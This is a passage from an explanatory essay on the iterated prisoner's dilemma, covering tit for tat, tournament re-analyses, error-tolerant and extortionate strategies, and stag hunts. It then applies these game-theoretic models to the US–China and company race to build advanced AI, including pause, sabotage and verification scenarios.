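Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton asked whether reciprocity could also spread in nature, where successful behaviour becomes more common through reproduction. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), they argued that it can get started in a population without cooperation, thrive among many other strategies and resist invasion once established. An example with two strategies and a *w* of 0.9 illustrates their argument. The table shows the total the player named on the left can expect from a match.

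| | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 |

In a population of constant defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player gets 9 from each match while everyone else gets about 10, so the strategy dies out. But if a small cluster of tit-for-tat players arrives, and a fraction *p* of each member's matches are with other members, each averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) per match. This is above 10 once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players in the same way, an asymmetry Axelrod compared to a ratchet. They get 14 from each match while the others get 30, and clustering makes them worse off because they get only 10 from one another.

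Clusters of cooperators can form just because neighbours meet more often than strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a grid on which every player plays once with each of four neighbours and then copies the most successful one. At a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator earns 3*R* + *S* = 9 and a defector earns 3*P* + *T* = 8. The defectors at the border therefore switch to cooperation, even though the players don't remember earlier moves.

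Cooperation is easier to reverse than Axelrod's "ratchet" suggests. Among tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates does as well as everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. With *w* at 0.9, a constant defector gets 50 points from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, a defector averages more than the 30 points the other players earn and can invade.

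Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak proved that no strategy can resist every possible group of invaders as large as the population using it. They also gave Axelrod some support by showing that strategies which never defect first and always retaliate at once can resist groups close to that size as *w* approaches 1. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports that a later strategy called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds, outperformed its rivals in simulations under a wide range of conditions.

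### Did tit for tat win because of who entered?

Rapoport and colleagues object that tit for tat's first victory depended on the tournament's format. Two programs that were not nice largely determined how the eight nice ones ranked. To reduce their influence, the researchers split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won only 11 percent of the time, while the original runner-up won 30 percent. This weakens the case for tit for tat but not for niceness, since nice programs won 99.7 percent of these tournaments. The researchers also point out that tit for tat would come last if programs were ranked by matches won. However, that criterion changes the game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to care whether they beat anyone.

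Most of the original code for Axelrod's second tournament survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the entries against one another 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first with an average of 2.878 points a move, just ahead of a program by Otto Borufsen with 2.861. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the re-runs and Borufsen's program won 31 percent, so Axelrod's single tournament could easily have had a different winner. When the researchers added one to four newer strategies, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how many they added.

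Tit for tat did much worse in a far larger field, dropping out of the top sixteen when Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies, for a total of 272. Learning algorithms had produced eleven of the top sixteen. These strategies cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result for any of Axelrod's entrants. It resembles tit for tat but can break out of feuds and checks every 25 moves whether the other player is responding. Cooperation had been unusually common in the original field, at 75 percent of moves, compared with 63 percent in the larger one. Tit for tat didn't win once in 50,000 repetitions of another large tournament, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

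These larger fields are not a neutral sample either, since people may have added strategies because they beat the ones already there. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tried to avoid this problem by drawing random fields from 195 strategies for about 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all conditions. Successful strategies still tended to be nice when matches were long and free of mistakes, and they returned both cooperation and defection. But contrary to Axelrod's advice, it helped to be clever and slightly envious, and to cooperate about as often as the rest of the field.

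Short matches favoured defection. In an earlier analysis, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), Glynatsi and Knight found that defecting strategies took over the top places once the chance of a match ending after each move reached about 10 percent (a *w* of 0.9). That is well above two-thirds, but the two-thirds threshold assumes an opponent who is sure to retaliate, and many opponents in a mixed field don't retaliate.

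### Mistakes and extortion

Tit for tat has a more serious weakness when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. However rare mistakes are, in a long enough match the players spend equal time in all four outcomes and average (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both chose every move by coin flip.

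A more generous player sometimes forgives a defection. Suppose the player forgives with probability *q* and each round is almost certain to be followed by another. An opponent who defects once gains 2, but loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − *q*. The opponent therefore has nothing to gain by defecting as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, which means *q* can be at most one-third. If two players both forgive with probability one-third and one of them defects by accident, they return to mutual cooperation after an average of two retaliations.

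Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy of repeating a move that earned 5 or 3 and changing one that earned 1 or 0. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Its weakness is that a player using it cooperates with a constant defector every other round.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of strategies among players who sometimes make mistakes. In their first simulations, defectors usually took over unless a strategy close to tit for tat was present at the start. That strategy eventually drove out the defectors and then gave way to a more generous one. When they later let players take their own last move into account, 90 percent of runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90 percent of those runs.

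More forgiving strategies don't always do better. When Knight and colleagues repeated Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 percent chance of error on each move, cooperation fell to 65 percent of moves. The winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, less than tit for tat did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, who had no reason to prepare for errors.

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described "zero-determinant" strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Tit for tat is one of them, since it makes the averages equal. Another, an extortionate strategy, cooperates with probability 7/8 after mutual cooperation, 7/16 after cooperating alone, 3/8 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. The extorter's average payoff always exceeds 1 by twice as much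 as the victim's does. A victim who always cooperates averages 2.25 while the extorter averages 3.5, and defecting more often would lower the victim's own payoff.

Extortion works badly against players who won't give in and against other extorters. An extorter and a tit for tat player average 1 each, because tit for tat makes their averages equal and the extorter's rule allows equal averages only at 1. Two extorters also end up with 1 each, since each can earn twice the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero. As extorters spread through a population, they more often meet opponents from whom they earn 1, while pairs of cooperators earn 3. Glynatsi and colleagues found that zero-determinant strategies usually do poorly in tournaments too, though a generous one came first when Knight and colleagues added a set of them to the field from Axelrod's second tournament.

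### A stag hunt between strategies

If players choose between tit for tat and constant defection for a whole match, instead of choosing each move, the game has the payoffs of a stag hunt. With *w* at 0.9, R is 30, T is 14, P is 10 and S is 9, and tit for tat is the better choice if the chance that the other player also chooses it is above 1 in 17. With *w* at 0.7, that chance must be above 27 percent. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* argues that most real dilemmas are like this, because people usually meet again or have reputations to protect.

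The temptation to exploit a cooperator then matters less than whether the players trust each other to reciprocate and can tell when someone has not. They may also disagree about which arrangement to follow. The folk theorem implies that there are usually many cooperative equilibria, some better for Alice and others better for Bob, and if each insists on a different one, both may defect. The essay therefore treats most of these problems as bargaining problems.

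Reciprocity can sustain cooperation only under certain conditions:

- The same players must meet repeatedly and recognise one another. They can sometimes create more rounds by dividing a large task into steps, as when countries scrap a few weapons at a time and check that the others have done the same before continuing.
- Each must be able to see what the other did, and soon. If a cheat could collect 5 for five rounds before anyone noticed, grim trigger would deter cheating only if *w* were at least 0.87 instead of 0.5.
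- The future must matter enough to both. If Hofstadter's buyer secretly learns that the dealer is about to die, the buyer has every reason to leave an empty bag.
- The injured player must still be able to retaliate. If one defection would leave the other side unable to respond, the player considering it faces a one-round game, however long both sides expect to survive.

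## Is the race to build advanced AI one of these games?

The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet in the race to build advanced AI, because a country or company that gets far enough ahead might leave the others unable to respond. The race would then be closer to a single game than a repeated one, and the order of the four payoffs would matter more than the players' patience.

### Two countries, two speeds

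*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model of the race, built at RAND, where Flood and Dresher ran their experiment. In the model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a cautious pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks.

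Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives. This loss represents harms such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

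Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25.

| Outcome for one country | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 70 | 50 |
| R: both are cautious | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| P: both accelerate | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 50 | 30 |
| S: is cautious alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 30 | 10 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain is a quarter of the 80 points between *A* and *B*, or 20 points. If *c* is 10, the gain is larger than *c* and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c* and a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

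In the stag hunt, a country gains 10 by being cautious if its rival is cautious too, but loses 20 if its rival accelerates. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of being cautious. With these values of *A*, *B* and *x*, the required chance is 20/*c*, so it falls to one-half when *c* is 40 and one-fifth when *c* is 100.

A smaller prize has a similar effect to a larger risk. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. If *A* were 50 instead of 100, a state that accelerated alone would gain only 7.5, and the game would be a stag hunt even with *c* at 10.

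### Build or pause

In RAND's model, the countries keep developing AGI whichever pace they choose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ikaxas, adds the option of not building at all. If both sides pause, each gets 0. If anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its makers lose control of it with probability *d*, and each side then loses *H*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

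Building alone is worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dH*. Neither side wants to break a joint pause if this is below 0, which means

*d* > *W*/(*W* + *H*).

The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Ikaxas was answering the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of catastrophe was well above 50 percent. In this model, the threshold is 50 percent or higher only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Ikaxas also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

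Above the threshold, a joint pause is stable, but pausing is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is likely enough to pause too. If *W* is 10, *H* is 90 and *d* is 20 percent, building alone is worth −10, so neither side would break a pause it trusted. But a side that pauses while the other builds gets −26, compared with −18 if it builds too. Pausing is therefore better only if the other side's chance of pausing is above 44 percent. With *d* at 11 percent, just over the threshold, that chance must be above about 90 percent.

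RAND's *c* is the extra harm that comes from haste, while Ikaxas's *d* applies to any superintelligence, however carefully it is developed. RAND's model therefore suits someone who thinks careful development would be safe enough, and Ikaxas's suits someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Ikaxas also assumes that a pause has no downside, which ignores any delay in new medicines or wealth. One reader objected that *W* might be as large as *H*, since a leader might hope that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. Ikaxas replied that government leaders don't currently think this way, though heads of AI companies might.

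In both models, a player who expects the rival to race should race too, because one racer is as dangerous as two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument for racing, that waiting protects nobody if ruin is equally likely whatever the second player does. But this argument gives no reason to race against a rival who is willing to hold back, and it fails if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose *c* in RAND's example is 10 with one racer and 35 with two. Each country then gets only 25 if both accelerate, so a country facing an accelerating rival does better to stay cautious and get 30. Accelerating against a cautious rival still brings 70 instead of 60. Game theorists call this game "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

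The players may also be unequal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a leading country and a laggard, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. If both care enough about avoiding catastrophe, both pause. In some cases the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. The temptation to race is strongest when the countries are almost level. Roussel and colleagues favour a moratorium but concede that the conditions for one currently look limited.

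### Are the United States and China in a stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw itself losing the race might go to war to prevent that. Racing would also make developers more likely to lose control of the AI. In RAND's terms, a larger *A* − *B* comes with a larger *c*, so we cannot conclude from the size of the prize alone that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a "trust dilemma".

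Babic and Wong reach the same conclusion from economics in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). One country's use of an AI model doesn't have to stop another from using it, and both gain from trade and from preventing mistakes that could lead to conflict. This is a good argument for cooperating on commercial AI, but a weaker one for military AI, where one country's advantage is the other's loss and shared benefits don't by themselves make R greater than T.

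*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the race a prisoner's dilemma on the grounds that states care more about relative capability than about safety. It defines a country's security as the country's own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability. But if ψ is below 1, both countries are more secure under this formula when they both race than when they both slow down, which makes the game Deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or the countries also count the harm from unsafe AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether speed is clearly good even for a selfish player. People can race for a prize that will hurt them, so the fact that they race does not show that racing is in their interest.

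Countries can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a more recent RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that come with AGI. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after including risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

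Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think sabotage could be a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that bid for dominance could expect rivals to sabotage its projects, so no state would try. The threat serves the same purpose as retaliation in tit for tat, and if it succeeds nobody has to carry it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, the countries could end up with Root's sabotage but no stability.

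### When the finish is near

RAND's repeated version ends when AGI arrives, so the continuation probability *w* is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Suppose *c* is 10 and both countries use grim trigger, staying cautious until the other accelerates. A country that accelerates first gains 20 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond, which has a probability of 1 − *w*. But it also loses 10 whenever AGI arrives, because someone will be accelerating. Leaving aside what the countries earn along the way, each does better by staying cautious if 20(1 − *w*) is less than 10, or *w* is above one-half. If *c* is only 2, *w* must be above 0.9.

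A round lasts as long as it takes to notice that a rival has accelerated and respond. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving within a year. With yearly inspections, *w* is 0.4 and mutual caution breaks down. With quarterly inspections and the same risk spread evenly over the year, *w* is about 0.8 and mutual caution holds. Faster detection can make up for AGI being closer, up to a point. Earnings before AGI arrives also help if mutual caution brings in more than mutual acceleration, and they matter most when AGI is far off.

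Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, and at high risk racing stops being an equilibrium. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, slowing down becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

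In an earlier evolutionary model, reciprocity also failed when the finish was near. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, simulated a population with three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and tit for tat. Unsafe players moved 1.5 times as fast but risked a disaster that would wipe out their own gains. In a race of 100 steps with a 75 percent risk, unsafe players made up 81 percent of the population, even though everyone would have been better off if all had been safe. In a race of a million steps, they made up a fifth or less. With more than two teams, unsafe play won over a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe team can beat the rest.

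In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Somewhat like tit-for-tat players, they were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. The findings about copying and falling behind came from exploratory analyses, and the second was only borderline significant. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm even careful developers.

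### Olson's small groups and Shubik's auction

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, so they might be able to provide some safety the way Olson's small groups provide collective goods. For example, a company that received a large enough share of the benefit from a new safety test would pay for it alone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that companies could develop shared safety benchmarks and jointly look for weaknesses in their systems. These are what Olson called inclusive goods, since one company's use of a test does not reduce another's.

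Slowing down is different because the companies are competing for the same customers. It resembles Olson's example of firms agreeing to restrict output, where any firm that stays out gains. A large company might gain enough from a safer industry to pay for research that its rivals can use, yet refuse to delay a product because it would lose its market to them.

The dollar auction fits another part of the race. The money a losing developer has spent on training models is mostly gone, like the second-highest bid. But data centres keep some of their value, since their owners can rent them out or run other software on them. This limits the losses but also makes it cheaper to keep bidding. If both bidders in Shubik's auction got back half of what they bid, another raise would look worthwhile once the rival's chance of stopping was above 5 percent, instead of 10. Unlike the auction, the race may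 also have several winners who make a profit, and companies can earn money from each model along the way.

### Where the fit fails

RAND's model assumes that both countries see the risks in the same way. Suppose instead that one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent, and that both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. The less worried government does better by building, whatever the other does. The more worried one would keep a joint pause, but if it knows what the other thinks, it should build too, according to Ikaxas's model. One of the governments would have to change its mind about the danger, since promises and inspections cannot fix this.

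The game may be Deadlock for some players. Ikaxas notes that this can happen to a side favoured to win. If that side has a 70 percent chance of winning, and catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good, it prefers a race to a joint pause as long as *d* is below about 4 percent.

Companies may be in Deadlock because they bear only part of the harm. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as lost profit. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and keeping to the pace of safety research would raise them by 5 percent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms prefer to race as long as that risk is below 5 percent a year. Most other people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Below 5 percent, the firms are not in a multipolar trap, because they get the outcome they prefer while exposing everyone else to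 the danger.

Governments can change the payoffs for companies through fines, liability or licences. If the players in RAND's example with *c* at 10 were companies, a fine of more than 10 for accelerating would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 20 would make caution dominant. No government has such authority over the United States and China. Governments must also be able to tell who is accelerating, which is difficult when companies can train models in private. Even good inspections may not be enough at the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability once a player is close enough to break out.

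Cooperation between companies is not always good for the public. In a prisoner's dilemma between two sellers, "cooperating" can mean keeping prices high. An agreement to release models more slowly might reduce danger, but it might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have made the same objection to government intervention.

### What restraint would reveal

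In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Their statements are weak evidence about the payoffs, because a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

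A company's actions would be better evidence than its statements, but a single act of restraint can fit several games. Suppose a company holds back a risky model while its rivals go on selling theirs. It may be cooperating alone. It may also expect its rivals to show similar restraint, as in a stag hunt, or want to encourage them to do so in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. And if releasing the model would drive away customers or expose the company to lawsuits, holding it back is the best choice whatever its rivals do. Joint action by two rivals is just as hard to interpret if neither had anything to gain by defecting.

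A better test would be a case in which one developer could verify that its main rivals had slowed down and could itself speed up without their noticing. If it sped up, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock. If it slowed down too, fear of retaliation could not be the reason, so a stag hunt would be more likely.
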